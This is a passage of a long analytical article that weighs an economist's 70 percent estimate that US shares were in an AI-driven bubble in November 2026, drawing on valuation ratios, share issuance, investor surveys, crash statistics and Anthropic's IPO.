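Based on past earnings, the premium fell by about a point, close to its dot-com bubble level of zero or below. Based on expected earnings, shares were no more expensive relative to bonds than in January, because the lower P/E offset higher interest rates. So the case for overvaluation grew stronger in 2026 only if analysts' forecasts are too high.

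Some comparisons make shares look worse because they use the ordinary bond yield, which is not adjusted for inflation. *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), from The Culled Criterion, a site with AI-assisted writers, put the ten-year government yield at 4.86 percent, less than 0.8 percentage points below forecast profits as a share of stock prices. Subtracting the real rate is fairer because companies' profits tend to rise with inflation, while the payments on an ordinary bond are fixed.

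### BlackRock's comparison with 2000

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, argues that AI shares are not in a bubble. Witherall's *Are AI stocks in a bubble?* compares today's four biggest spenders on AI data centers with the four technology leaders of early 2000. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta trade at about 18 times the earnings that analysts expect two years ahead. In 2000 the figure for Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and Oracle was nearly 70.

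The contrast also holds for a different set of companies from BlackRock's. In October 2026 the five largest technology companies in the S&P 500 traded at about 23 times expected earnings, compared with about 65 times a month before the market's peak in 2000, according to cash.ch's *Milliardäre warnen vor einer Börsen-Blase*.

Chipmakers' shares had risen 47 percent a year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Yet in August 2026 they cost about 20 times expected earnings, the same as in January 2023. Analysts now expect chipmakers' 2026 earnings to be 3.4 times what they forecast at the start of 2023. Witherall concludes that prices rose because companies earned more, not because investors paid more for each dollar of profit.

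This is strong evidence that the largest technology companies are not repeating 2000, but weaker evidence about the whole market, which Lamont is judging. By his figures, the whole market's forward P/E in January was only slightly below its March 2000 level. Since the technology leaders were much cheaper than in 2000, other companies must have been more expensive.

Figures from June also suggest that high prices were widespread. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’* that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up more than 41 percent of its value and 33 percent of its earnings. Investors were therefore paying about 40 percent more for a dollar of these companies' profits than for a dollar of the other companies' profits, a modest difference by the standards of 2000. But the forward P/E of the market as a whole later fell to 17.7, even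 further below its level in 2000, which supports BlackRock.

BlackRock's other argument is that demand for computing already exceeds supply. In the late 1990s, companies laid broadband cables years before they had customers, whereas in 2026 customers were paying in advance for several years of computing capacity, and even three-year-old Nvidia chips were getting more expensive to rent. "We have supply shortages," BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, told a conference in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An AI bubble?* (2026). In October he still described bottlenecks as the opposite of a bubble, and he kept to that view during November's sell-off, according to a German profile, *Larry Fink*.

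Ken Griffin, who founded the hedge fund Citadel, said on 20 October that investors were almost certainly in an AI bubble. A German report, *KI-Blase platzt „mit Sicherheit“?*, points out that he and Fink don't necessarily disagree, because Griffin was talking about the prices investors pay and Fink about the need for data centers. Lamont makes the same distinction when he says overbuilding is not a bubble.

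The shortage is good evidence that the data centers have customers. But it also lets chipmakers charge high prices, which raises the profits in the P/E ratios. If supply catches up, those profits may shrink, and shares that looked cheap at 20 times earnings will prove to have been expensive. BlackRock also has an interest in the answer, since Witherall's article ends by promoting two of the firm's AI funds.

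### How a building boom raises profits

An analyst told Fortune (2026) in March that "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves", which he called quite rare. Such a bubble could arise partly because of accounting rules.

Suppose a technology company buys $100 of chips that cost the chipmaker $30 to produce. The chipmaker reports a $70 profit at once. The buyer spreads the $100 over the five years it expects to use the chips, so it subtracts only $20 from its profit in the first year. Together the two companies report an extra $50 of profit before anyone has paid for an AI service. If the buyer orders nothing the next year, the chipmaker makes no profit from it, but the buyer still subtracts $20. Their combined profit that year is $20 lower than if the buyer had never bought the chips, unless customers have started to pay for AI services that use them.

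Both companies follow the rules, and the purchase may turn out well. But during a building boom, total profits are higher than they would be if spending were steady, so shares look cheaper by their P/E ratios.

The effect could be large. Citadel Securities estimated that AI-related companies produced nearly 70 percent of the S&P 500's earnings growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg Opinion columnist in Mint. The columnist doubts that there is a bubble, but calls the pace of profit growth unsustainable and expects profits to fall for a while. Some chipmakers also help finance their own customers. Michael O'Rourke of JonesTrading told reporters at cash.ch that these customers would not buy the chips without that financing.

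### Lamont's case against the growth forecasts

Lamont had already argued in June, in *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*, that the forecasts were too optimistic. He cited figures from the market strategist Ed Yardeni. In early May, analysts expected S&P 500 companies' earnings to grow by 20.2 percent a year over the next three to five years. The highest such forecast in the dot-com bubble was 18.6 percent.

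Analysts' long-term forecasts are usually too high. Since 1985 they have predicted growth of 13 percent a year on average, and actual growth has been about 7 percent. The table shows what $100 of yearly profit would become after five years if the current forecast were right, if it were too high by the usual six points, and if growth only matched the historical average:

| Yearly growth | Profit after five years |
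|---|---|
| 20.2% (the forecast) | $251 |
| 14.2% (the forecast minus the usual error) | $194 |
| 7% (the historical average) | $140 |

Even with growth at twice its historical average, then, profits would be 23 percent below the forecast.

Lamont argues that very high forecasts are a warning about share prices too, and bases this on *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024). They built an index of expected long-term earnings growth for S&P 500 companies and found that it predicted both analysts' errors and stock returns. They argue that good news about profits makes investors too optimistic about the distant future, so they push prices up, and the market does badly when profits then disappoint them.

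High share prices may also cause high forecasts. Lamont's example is South Korea, where prices had tripled in a year while forward P/Es fell, because expected earnings rose even faster. Analysts may have raised their forecasts after good news from Korean technology companies, and investors then paid more for the shares. Or prices may have risen first, and analysts then raised their forecasts to justify them. If the second explanation is right, a low forward P/E is weak evidence against a bubble, because the earnings forecasts depend on the share price.

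Lamont also describes a time he was wrong. In 2016 he thought Tesla was absurdly overvalued and told his Harvard students so. Over the next five years the company grew so fast that it seemed to justify the price. He accepts that the same could happen to the whole market by 2031, but writes that the optimism is "yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999".

His argument has a gap, because the forecasts he criticizes cover three to five years, while a forward P/E uses only the coming year's earnings, which are easier to predict. He notes that relatively few analysts still publish long-term forecasts. The chipmakers' results also show that recent forecasts were much too low in the industry that matters most to the AI boom. But in Bordalo and colleagues' theory, a run of good surprises makes investors too optimistic, so the same record of beating forecasts can be evidence for or against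 a bubble.

A modest error in earnings forecasts would be enough to make the market look expensive again. If next year's earnings come in 7 percent below forecasts, the forward P/E of 17.7 should have been 19.1, its ten-year average. If they come in 20 percent below, it should have been about 22, as it was in January.

In March 2024 Lamont guessed that prices would have to rise another 50 to 100 percent to meet his test for overvaluation. The S&P 500's record of about 7,800, set on 6 October 2026, was roughly 50 percent above its level when he wrote, so it was only just at the low end of his range.

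Some of the best-known opinions in 2026 came from investors, who disagreed with one another. Griffin saw a bubble. In June Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, said his bubble indicators were close to their 1929 and 2000 levels but had not reached them. In October Howard Marks, the co-chairman of Oaktree Capital, who judged the dot-com peak correctly, thought investors were not yet reckless enough for a bubble.

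### Investors had become gloomier

Bubble beliefs require hope of further gains as well as worry about prices, and by November 2026 there was much more evidence of worry.

Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers from 6 to 12 November, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. The managers had cut their net overweight in technology from 37 to 12 percent. A record net 38 percent said companies were investing too much, and 52 percent expected at least one of the large data-center companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Michael Hartnett, a strategist at the bank, summed up the results as "Euphoria on boom & AI over."

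Investors with bubble beliefs would keep buying, but these managers were selling technology shares in the same weeks that Lamont was collecting his evidence on issuance.

They had not given up on shares altogether. They held only 3.6 percent of their assets in cash and expected the S&P 500 to end 2027 at 7,926, according to *Tech-Aktien*, a German report on the survey. Goldman Sachs forecast 8,700 and called that a 17 percent rise, so the managers were expecting about 7 percent. Someone who buys an overpriced share to sell at a profit hopes for a larger gain than that over more than a year.

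The managers also named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. Dagens PS's *Förvaltarna flyr techaktier* puts the share who chose it at 34 percent. This is weak evidence that they think there is a bubble, because a manager can fear one that hasn't formed. The share was also down from 45 percent a year earlier, when 53 percent said that AI shares were already in a bubble, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*. It may have fallen partly because managers' fears changed, since another 31 percent now named a debt crisis at a large AI company.

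Surveys of individual investors matter more for this sign, because Lamont built his original test on one. The Mint columnist cites the American Association of Individual Investors' survey, which asks members whether they expect share prices to rise or fall. Optimists regularly outnumbered pessimists by more than 20 percentage points in the late 1990s, but pessimists led by 8 points in the fall of 2026.

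Pessimists led optimists by 8 points, so at most 46 percent of the members can have been optimists (46 + 54 = 100), and no more than that can have held bubble beliefs. The true figure was probably much lower, because some members are neutral and some optimists think prices are fair. In April 2000, the Yale survey implied that at least 48.6 percent of investors held bubble beliefs. The comparison is rough because the two surveys ask different questions of different people, but it does not suggest a mania.

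Some investors were still enthusiastic. Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, said the boom had attracted investors who had no idea what they were buying. In mid-November, users of Stocktwits, a social network for traders, were bullish about a large Nasdaq fund and "extremely bullish" about Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Says AI ‘Euphoria’ Is Over After Fund Managers Cut Tech Exposure*. But people who post about shares every day are among the keenest traders in any market, so they are a poor guide to what most investors think.

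### Whether talk of a bubble rules one out

The Mint columnist goes further and argues that "the more people see a bubble, the less likely there is to be one". The columnist recalls that in the late 1990s everyone thought they were brilliant at picking stocks and few people urged caution. In 2026 investors worried about wars, government debt and losing their jobs to AI. Marks similarly thinks that constant comparisons with earlier bubbles show that investors know the risks.

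Lamont had answered this argument the previous winter with old headlines from The New York Times. In February 1929 the paper reported that a broker was defending stock speculation against the claim that it was gambling. In June it described a stormy Senate debate with the words "Speculative Orgy Decried". In January 1999 a headline read "Economists Reject Notion Of Stock Market 'Bubble'", which would have made no sense unless others were calling the market a bubble. In March 2000 the paper reported that the Nobel Prize-winning economist Franco Modigliani had begun selling his shares about a year earlier because he thought there was a bubble.

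Lamont also cites a count by James Mackintosh of The Wall Street Journal, who found that journalists used the word "bubble" increasingly often in the late 1990s, reaching almost 6,000 mentions in 1999. The number did not peak until 2002, after prices had fallen a long way.

The headlines refute the claim that a bubble cannot happen while people are talking about one, but they do not establish Lamont's opposite rule of thumb, that anyone who has to ask whether there is a bubble is probably in one or close to one. To support it, he would need to show that people talk less about bubbles when there isn't one. He says he has not done a rigorous analysis over time, and the columnist points out that for the past two decades people have announced during market dips that a bubble had burst. Lamont also mentions a 2025 study of individual stocks in which Robin Greenwood and Christian Stolborg found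 little use of words like "bubble".

The headlines also don't refute the stronger half of the columnist's argument, that there are too few optimists. In 1999 there were many doubters, but even more people expected to get rich. Lamont's definition requires both doubters and optimists, so a market in which most people are only worried does not meet it.

### Who was buying

Inflows are hard to define because anyone who buys an existing share buys it from another investor, so the purchase adds no money to the market as a whole. Lamont therefore looks for new buyers, but he has not specified how many would be enough.

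Whether one counts people or dollars also matters. Under President Trump's tax law, the Los Angeles Times reports, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each baby born from 2025 through 2028 whose parents open one. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, so the program could create millions of new shareholders, but it would add only about $3.6 billion a year, or about 0.005 percent of the market's value.

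Companies were still paying out more in dividends than they raised by selling shares, so existing shareholders could have bought all the new shares by reinvesting their dividends. The rise in issuance therefore doesn't prove that new money was coming in.

Lamont's best figures on inflows, including those on South Korean buyers, cover 2025. Korea's own market has boomed since then, which gave Korean investors larger gains to spend on US shares but also a good reason to keep their money at home. Their US purchases could therefore have risen or fallen.

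In another post, *Dumb money triumphant*, Lamont treated the recent success of individual investors as a sign of speculative froth, though he still doubted that the market was in a bubble. The shares they pick do worse than the market on average, so he thinks conditions are unusual when they are winning. Their gains may attract newcomers, which is how the feedback loop in his definition works. But their success only shows that people who already owned shares did well.

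The Mint columnist also reported that a growing number of companies were withdrawing or postponing their IPOs, a sign that demand was weakening. Those companies would have had little reason to wait if many new investors had been eager to buy.

### How firmly the three signs were present

By mid-November, US shares were clearly very expensive relative to past profits. Whether they were overvalued depended on forecasts of profits that the AI building boom was helping to produce. That is a good reason to distrust the low forward P/E, and it makes overvaluation the best supported of the three signs, though the evidence still falls short of the "obviously overvalued" in Lamont's definition. Bubble beliefs had been clear in 2024 and 2025, but the fall 2026 surveys point more to worry than to hope of further gains. The evidence for inflows was thin, and Lamont has no standard for judging it.

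Since January, issuance had moved toward a bubble while bubble beliefs had moved away from one. Lamont's verdict changed because he gives issuance and overvaluation the most weight. Someone who weighed all four signs equally would have had much less reason to change their mind.

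## What a 70 percent chance of a bubble means

The 70 percent figure is Lamont's personal judgment of the chance that the US market was already in a bubble "as of November 2026". He has no formula for combining his four signs, so nobody can recalculate the figure from his data, and the difference between 70 and 65 or 75 probably means little.

The estimate describes the present and is not a forecast. Lichtenberg notes that Lamont was not predicting a market peak. Someone could agree with him and still expect shares to rise for another year.

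The percentage also doesn't measure how overpriced shares are. Lamont thinks a bubble is likely but doesn't consider prices absurd, so he may have a fairly mild bubble in mind. In mid-2026 Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of GMO, used the same number for the size of the fall he expected, "closer to a 70% decline than a 50% decline", according to InvestorPlace's *Grantham's 70% Crash Call Has a Problem* (2026).

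The other 30 percent covers two kinds of doubt. One is about facts, such as whether companies will earn as much as analysts expect, which will become clear with time. The other is about what counts as a bubble. Lamont told Fortune that net issuance "has turned positive, but it's not strongly positive", and people who agree on all the data could still disagree about how much issuance counts as strong, and so about whether to call the market a bubble.

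### How long a bubble can last

In his post on the IPO wave, Lamont wrote that bubbles "can last for years". The Japanese market peaked about three years after NTT's listing in 1987, and the US market peaked more than four and a half years after Netscape's listing in 1995. If SpaceX's listing in June 2026 also marked the beginning of a bubble, the same intervals would put the peak in early to mid-2029 or at the start of 2031.

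That is arithmetic, not a prediction by Lamont. He chose both examples because a large bubble followed them. A fair test would also include famous IPOs that no bubble followed, such as Saudi Aramco's.

A bubble's length also depends on the start date chosen. The dot-com bubble lasted almost five years if it began with Netscape's listing, but closer to one if only the really crazy phase counts, which Lamont dates to 1999 and 2000.

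Lamont thinks a bubble can end without a crash. Suppose shares cost 40 times yearly profits. If profits grow by 7 percent a year and share prices stay flat for ten years, the ratio falls to about 20. That would be a terrible decade for investors, especially after inflation.

### Why the 2024 figures are not comparable

In March 2024 Lamont put the chance that a bubble would occur at some point in the next five years at 30 to 45 percent, two or three times the historical rate of 15 percent. His later estimate of 70 percent is the chance that the market was in a bubble in one particular month, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

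A bubble is much more likely to occur at some point in five years than to be under way in any given month. The difference depends on how long bubbles last. If each of the three US bubbles Lamont counted in the past century lasted two years, the market spent 6 years out of 100 in a bubble, so a month chosen at random has a 6 percent chance of falling in one. The chance is 3 percent if they lasted one year each and 12 percent if they lasted four. Doubling or tripling these for AI, as he did, gives a range of 6 to 36 percent.

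The 70 percent can also be converted into an estimate for the five years that Lamont was considering in 2024. That period includes November 2026, so the chance of a bubble during it must now be at least 70 percent. Suppose that, if there was no bubble yet, there was a 20 percent chance of one starting by March 2029. That adds 6 points (20 percent of the remaining 30), for a total of 76 percent. On that assumption, Lamont's estimate for the same five years rose from 30–45 percent to roughly 76 percent, which is larger than the change in the published figures.

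### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence in a bubble ÷ chance of seeing it outside one)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a bubble (an illustrative figure, not Lamont's). The odds are then 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. A 70 percent chance means odds of 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. To move from 40 to 70 percent, the person needs evidence that is 3.5 times as likely in a bubble as outside one (2.33 ÷ 0.67).

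Of 100 hypothetical markets, suppose 40 are in a bubble. The evidence appears in 35 of those 40 and in 15 of the other 60. Someone who sees the evidence knows that the market is one of the 50 markets where it appears, and 35 of those, or 70 percent, are in a bubble.

The answer depends heavily on the starting point:

| Chance of a bubble before the evidence | How many times likelier the evidence must be in a bubble to reach 70 percent |
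|---|---|
| 6% | 37 |
| 12% | 17 |
| 30% | 5.4 |
| 40% | 3.5 |
| 45% | 2.9 |

Someone who starts from the historical frequency of bubbles would need overwhelming evidence to reach 70 percent. Lamont had good reason to start much higher in 2026, because he already saw three of his four signs in January. But if those signs are his reason for starting at 40 percent, he cannot use them again to get from 40 to 70. Only changes after January can justify that increase, mainly the share sales, the rise in real interest rates and the gloomier mood among investors.

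The share sales are the best candidate for strong evidence of a bubble, but companies may also have sold shares to pay for data centers. Suppose a bubble would always produce share sales like those of 2026, and a building boom without a bubble would produce them half the time. The sales would then be twice as likely in a bubble as outside one, which would raise the chance of a bubble from 40 to 57 percent. Investors' gloom is evidence against a bubble. If it were 0.7 times as likely in a bubble as outside one, the rest of the evidence would have to be 5 times as likely in a bubble to raise the chance to 70 percent (3.5 ÷ 0.7).

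An estimate of 70 percent is defensible for someone who was already close to calling a bubble in January and thinks companies sold shares mainly because prices were high. It is too high for someone who thinks the companies sold mainly to pay for construction.

### What followed earlier price surges

A bubble can do investors great harm even if no one knows when it will end. *Bubbles for Fama* has the most useful data on how often large price rises end in a crash. Greenwood and colleagues designed its tests of Fama's objection to avoid hindsight.

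They divided US companies into 48 industries, used returns from 1926 to 2014, and weighted each company by size. Besides doubling in two years and beating the market by 100 percentage points, an industry had to return at least 50 percent over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. They counted the first month in which an industry qualified, then ignored any new surge in that industry for two years. This gave them the 40 surges, 21 of which ended in a crash (a fall of at least 40 percent within two years).

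They then repeated the test with lower and higher thresholds:

| Minimum two-year return, both in total and above the market | Number of surges | Followed by a crash | Average return over the next two years, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3 points |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1 point |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0 points |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14 points |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10 points |

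For comparison, an industry in an ordinary month had a 14 percent chance of a crash in the next two years. Average returns were poor only after the largest surges, and that result had only marginal statistical significance.

Average returns after a 100 percent surge looked normal because large gains and large losses offset each other. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42 percent over two years, and the other 19 gained an average of 46 percent. Health care reached the 100 percent threshold in April 1978 and returned another 70 percent over the next two years. Computer hardware reached it in March 1999 and more than doubled again over the next 17 months, but by March 2001 it was 32 percent below its March 1999 level.

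The pattern was similar abroad. In 31 other countries, Greenwood and colleagues found 107 surges between 1987 and 2012, and 53 of them ended in a crash.

### Which surges crashed

Greenwood and colleagues also compared the surges that crashed with those that didn't. Before a crash, prices had usually risen faster in the second year than in the first, and they had become more volatile. Shares of younger companies had done especially well. CAPE for the whole market averaged 25 before the surges that crashed and 19 before the others, and prices were also higher relative to the accounting value of companies' assets.

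Share issuance also helped predict crashes. In the industries that crashed, 34 percent of companies had either gone public in the past year or increased their share count by at least 5 percent, compared with 22 percent in the industries that didn't crash. When the proportion of issuers was 10 percentage points higher, the industry's return over the next two years was about 11 points lower on average.

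The researchers tested 11 features, so one or two might have seemed useful by luck. Issuance passed a test that limits the expected proportion of such false findings to 10 percent, but it failed a stricter test designed to avoid any. It was also a weaker guide to crashes in the other countries. These results support Lamont's use of issuance, but they do not show that it is a better guide than the other features.

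Another difference is that *Bubbles for Fama* counts companies, while Lamont adds up dollars. SpaceX is one issuer by the paper's measure, however much it is worth. Alphabet's June sale alone would not have made it count as an issuer, because $85 billion was well under 5 percent of its market value. The paper therefore supports treating issuance as a warning when many companies in an industry are issuing shares, but in 2026 a few enormous companies accounted for the switch to net selling.

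Neither trading volume nor growth in companies' sales helped distinguish the US surges that crashed from those that did not. Volume was high in both groups. Lamont includes heavy speculative trading in his definition of a bubble, so volume may help identify one, but an investor could not have used it to predict whether a crash was coming.

### From a bubble to a crash

Greenwood and colleagues' figures can turn Lamont's estimate into a rough chance of a crash. This is again an illustration. Suppose a bubble has the same 53 percent chance of ending in a crash within two years as an industry that has doubled, and a market without a bubble has the ordinary 14 percent chance:

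0.70 × 53% + 0.30 × 14% = 41%

Even someone who fully accepted Lamont's 70 percent would then think a 40 percent fall within two years was less likely than not.

The true figure for the whole market is probably lower, because some industries usually hold up when others collapse, which makes market-wide falls of 40 percent rarer. If crashes were half as likely in both cases, the figure would be 21 percent. Greenwood and colleagues cite a 2016 study by William Goetzmann of national stock markets that had doubled in a year. He too found that crashes became more likely, but only modestly.

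The US market's rise also did not qualify as a surge by their standard. The S&P 500's record in October 2026 was about 50 percent above its level in March 2024. Their main condition, beating the market by 100 percentage points, cannot apply to the market itself.

Their method fits chipmakers better. Chipmakers' shares rose an average of 47 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, or about 116 percent over two years. The market as a whole rose by about a third in just under two years to January 2026. Chipmakers therefore beat it by very roughly 80 points, which is enough to pass the 75 percent threshold in the table but not the 100 percent one. About a third of the industries that passed the 75 percent threshold crashed.

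A crash in one industry can also hurt the rest of the market. After the 40 surges, the US market as a whole returned nothing on average over two years, and it lost 13 percent after the 21 that ended in a crash. Greenwood and colleagues found that investors who left a surging industry did better by moving their money into safe short-term debt than into other shares.

The 53 percent may also be too low for a bubble as Lamont defines it. Greenwood and colleagues selected industries by price alone, so their sample includes justified booms, which probably crash less often than bubbles.

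### How anyone could score the estimate

Forecasters often score a probability by subtracting it from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squaring the result. Lower scores are better. Lamont's 70 percent scores 0.09 if the market was in a bubble and 0.49 if it was not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a bubble. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) surveys the many definitions economists have proposed. Lamont does not claim that his four signs are the only or best way to identify one, according to Antena 3's *„Încă nu suntem într-o bulă AI* (2026), a Romanian report on his January interview. Institutions with large research staffs also disagree. CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai, points out in its article *AI Bubble* that the Bank of England and Goldman Sachs published reports on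 the same day in October 2025 that reached different conclusions about the market.

Waiting may not settle whether US stocks are in a bubble now, because economists still disagree about 2021, which Lamont counts as a bubble. A 70 percent estimate made in November 2021 would have a Brier score of 0.09 if there was a bubble then, as Lamont believes, and 0.49 if there was not.

Lamont thinks a bubble can end without a crash, so he does not treat a crash as the test of whether he is right. He quotes Franco Modigliani, who did accept that test. Modigliani had called the market a bubble, and in March 2000 he said "If it doesn't come, I'm wrong" about the collapse he expected.

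Grantham's forecasts are easier to check. In July 2023 he gave a 70 percent chance of a crash like those of 1929 and 2000. By July 2026 it had not come, and the Nasdaq 100 had risen more than 150 percent since January 2023, according to an InvestorPlace columnist who was arguing that investors should stay in the market. A single miss does not discredit a 70 percent forecast, because three in ten such forecasts should fail. Judging whether someone's probabilities are reliable requires many forecasts, but by Lamont's count the US has had only three bubbles in a century.

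Long-term returns would be a fairer test of whether shares were overvalued. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* found that high CAPE readings clearly preceded low returns over ten years but had no relationship with returns over one year. A ten-year test starting in November 2026 would end in 2036. Even then, low returns would not show whether investors had been trading speculatively, and bad luck can also cause a poor decade.

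Another option is to choose a panel in advance, such as the 16 economists Lamont named in 2024, and ask them in 2031 whether November 2026 was a bubble by his definition. They would know by then whether prices had crashed, which would probably influence their answers, but Lamont could not choose the judges after seeing the result.

Researchers at London Business School and Cambridge used the language of press coverage to estimate the chance of an AI stock bubble in September 2026. newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* reports that one of the researchers' models gave 97 percent and two others gave about 40. Lamont's 70 percent falls between them, but the wide range shows how much such estimates depend on the method, even when the same researchers make them all.

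Until there is an agreed outcome, readers can check whether Lamont's estimate changes consistently. He told Fortune that three conditions, beginning with a successful Anthropic IPO, would make him certain, so his estimate has to fall if they aren't all met. For example, if he thought there was an even chance of all three being met, failure to meet them should lower his estimate from 70 to 40 percent, because the average of 100 and 40 is 70. This works only if he keeps judging the same month, since the market could also enter or leave a bubble after November 2026.

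## Since the estimate: Anthropic's listing and falling share prices

Lamont told Fortune that three conditions would take him from 70 percent to certainty. Two were a successful Anthropic IPO and a wave of smaller IPOs like the one in 2021, with hundreds of companies going public at about five a week, Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, the day after Fortune published the estimate. By 4 December its shares were at a record high, but there was no sign of the smaller IPOs, and the overall market was well below its October peak.

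### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion. The banks that underwrote the sale then used their option to buy extra shares, which lifted the total to roughly $93.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. That was more than SpaceX raised in June.

The first trade on the Nasdaq exchange was at $111.50, but the price dropped to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Over the next two weeks the shares fell well below the offer price and then rose far above it:

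| Date | Price ($) | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | 111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | 97.17 | +17% |
| 25 November, low | 73.85 | −11% |
| 27 November, close | 91.88 | +11% |
| 30 November, close | 106.45 | +28% |
| 4 December, close | 126.00 | +52% |

The low comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the later closing prices from a German market report, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). *Anthropic Aktie* gives several reasons for the 16 percent jump on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, which investors took as a sign of strength. An analyst had predicted strong revenue growth. MSCI had also added Anthropic to its world indexes, so funds that track them had to buy the shares at any price.

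Investors traded almost 380 million Anthropic shares that day, about a third of the number sold in the IPO. Lamont's definition of a bubble includes unusually heavy trading, and this volume seems to fit, although new listings often trade heavily and the index funds accounted for some of the buying.

### Whether the IPO was a success

Lamont did not tell Fortune what would count as a success. The IPO clearly succeeded in raising money. Investors' enthusiasm is usually measured by the gain from the offer price to the first day's close, which Baker and Wurgler include in their index of market sentiment. In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, Lamont cites Ritter's average first-day gain of about 19 percent. He says the average rises during IPO waves, when many shares double on their first day, and that it rose dramatically in the bubble of 2020 and 2021.

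Anthropic's 17 percent first-day gain is therefore ordinary and far smaller than the doublings of 1999 and 2021. The Nasdaq composite, an index of all the shares on that exchange, fell 2.3 percent the same day, so Anthropic beat the market by about 20 percent, which is still ordinary. Sandeep Rao of the investment firm Leverage Shares told reporters that unprofitable technology companies typically gain 26 to 30 percent.

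The first-day gain may understate demand, because the underwriters had already raised the offer price above their initial range. But Rao also said that professional traders dominated the first day and individual investors mostly stayed out. In a mania, one would expect individuals to rush in.

The answer also depends on the date. On 25 November, investors who had bought at the offer price were losing money, and the IPO looked like a failure. By 4 December they were up 52 percent. On that evidence, the IPO has met Lamont's condition for now, which by itself should raise his estimate somewhat above 70 percent.

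### What the listing adds to issuance

Lamont wrote in his November post for Acadian Asset Management that Anthropic's IPO, if it went ahead as expected, would lift 12-month net issuance above its 2021 peak. His total of 3.1 percent of market value, most of it from SpaceX, did not include Anthropic.

How much Anthropic adds depends on what the company is worth. Kiplinger's *Why Anthropic’s Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check* says the offer price implied a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. That figure probably includes shares not yet issued, such as those employees can claim through stock options. On 4 December the market value was about $1.66 trillion at $126 a share, which implies 13.2 billion shares. At $83, those shares would be worth only $1.1 trillion.

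With 13.2 billion shares, Anthropic was worth about $1.28 trillion at its first close. Adding that to both Lamont's total and the value of the market brings his total to $3.7 trillion, or 4.7 percent of the market. At the 4 December price, the percentage would be just over 5. In January, Lamont put the dot-com peak at more than 5 percent, but his January and November figures are not directly comparable.

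The Irish Times called the flotation another potential warning sign of a bubble. By Lamont's measure it is a large one, but about 95 percent of the new total comes from two companies. Investors bought about 8.5 percent of Anthropic, twice the proportion SpaceX had planned to sell. Counting only the cash the two companies raised, net issuance is still less than half a percent of market value. It is also far below what US companies pay in dividends, so Lamont's March 2024 test remains unmet.

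The previous winter, Lamont had written that a listing by only one of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would not be a wave, but that listings by all three at $1 trillion each would be. He did not say whether two would count. SpaceX and Anthropic have together brought nearly $4 trillion of shares to the market, more than the $3 trillion in his example, so they qualify as a wave by value.

### The missing wave of smaller IPOs

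Five IPOs a week would be 260 a year, compared with 311 in 2021 and an average of about 200. Lamont uses Ritter's count, which is much narrower than the US Securities and Exchange Commission's. The SEC's count of 208 for the first half of 2026, or eight a week, therefore doesn't show that his condition of five a week has been met.

The commission's count can be roughly converted to Ritter's. The commission counted 180 IPOs in the first half of 2025, a pace of about 360 a year, while Ritter counted 90 for the whole year, about a quarter as many. A quarter of 208 is 52, or two IPOs a week, which is slightly more than in 2025 and well below five a week.

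Winston Chua, an analyst at the fund-data company EPFR, described the same pattern to Reuters in late November. The dollar volume of share sales was at a record, "yet deal count is modest", Daily Maverick reports. He thinks this concentration in a few companies may explain why the market had so far absorbed the new shares.

Lamont told Reuters that every stock market bubble he knows of has had a huge wave of issuance, "including tons of IPOs". By that standard 2026 does not look like a bubble, because it has had two enormous IPOs and not many others.

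However, the AI industry may be unlikely to produce many IPOs. Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings point out on Bernstein's blog, econjared, that building AI models has very high fixed costs, so fewer companies may go public, at much higher valuations. They found about half as many IPOs in the latest five years as in 1995–2000, but the average IPO was about twice as large. If they are right, an AI bubble could grow very large without meeting Lamont's second condition. That would be a reason to drop the condition, but dropping it would remove one of the few tests he has stated as a number.

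### The January list in early December

In January Lamont listed five things that might happen in a full-blown AI bubble. Here is how they stood on 4 December:

| What Lamont imagined | Position in early December 2026 | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one IPO every business day, many doubling on the first day | About two a week in the first half of the year, on the rough conversion above; Anthropic gained 17 percent | No |
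| SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic all go public | SpaceX and Anthropic have; OpenAI will probably list in 2027 | Two of three |
| The Magnificent Seven issue $1 trillion of shares | $276 billion net in the year to November | No |
| The Nasdaq 100 doubles in a year | The broader Nasdaq composite is up 4.1 percent in 2026 | No |
| CAPE rises to 80 | 39.4 in November (provisional) | No |

Meta's plan to raise nearly $98 billion could bring the Magnificent Seven's total to about $374 billion, if Lamont's figure includes none of that money. CAPE has hardly moved since the summer, when Financial Mail's *The bubble that isn’t quite a bubble yet* (2026) cited a JPMorgan figure of about 41. For CAPE to reach 80, share prices would have to double unless average earnings fell.

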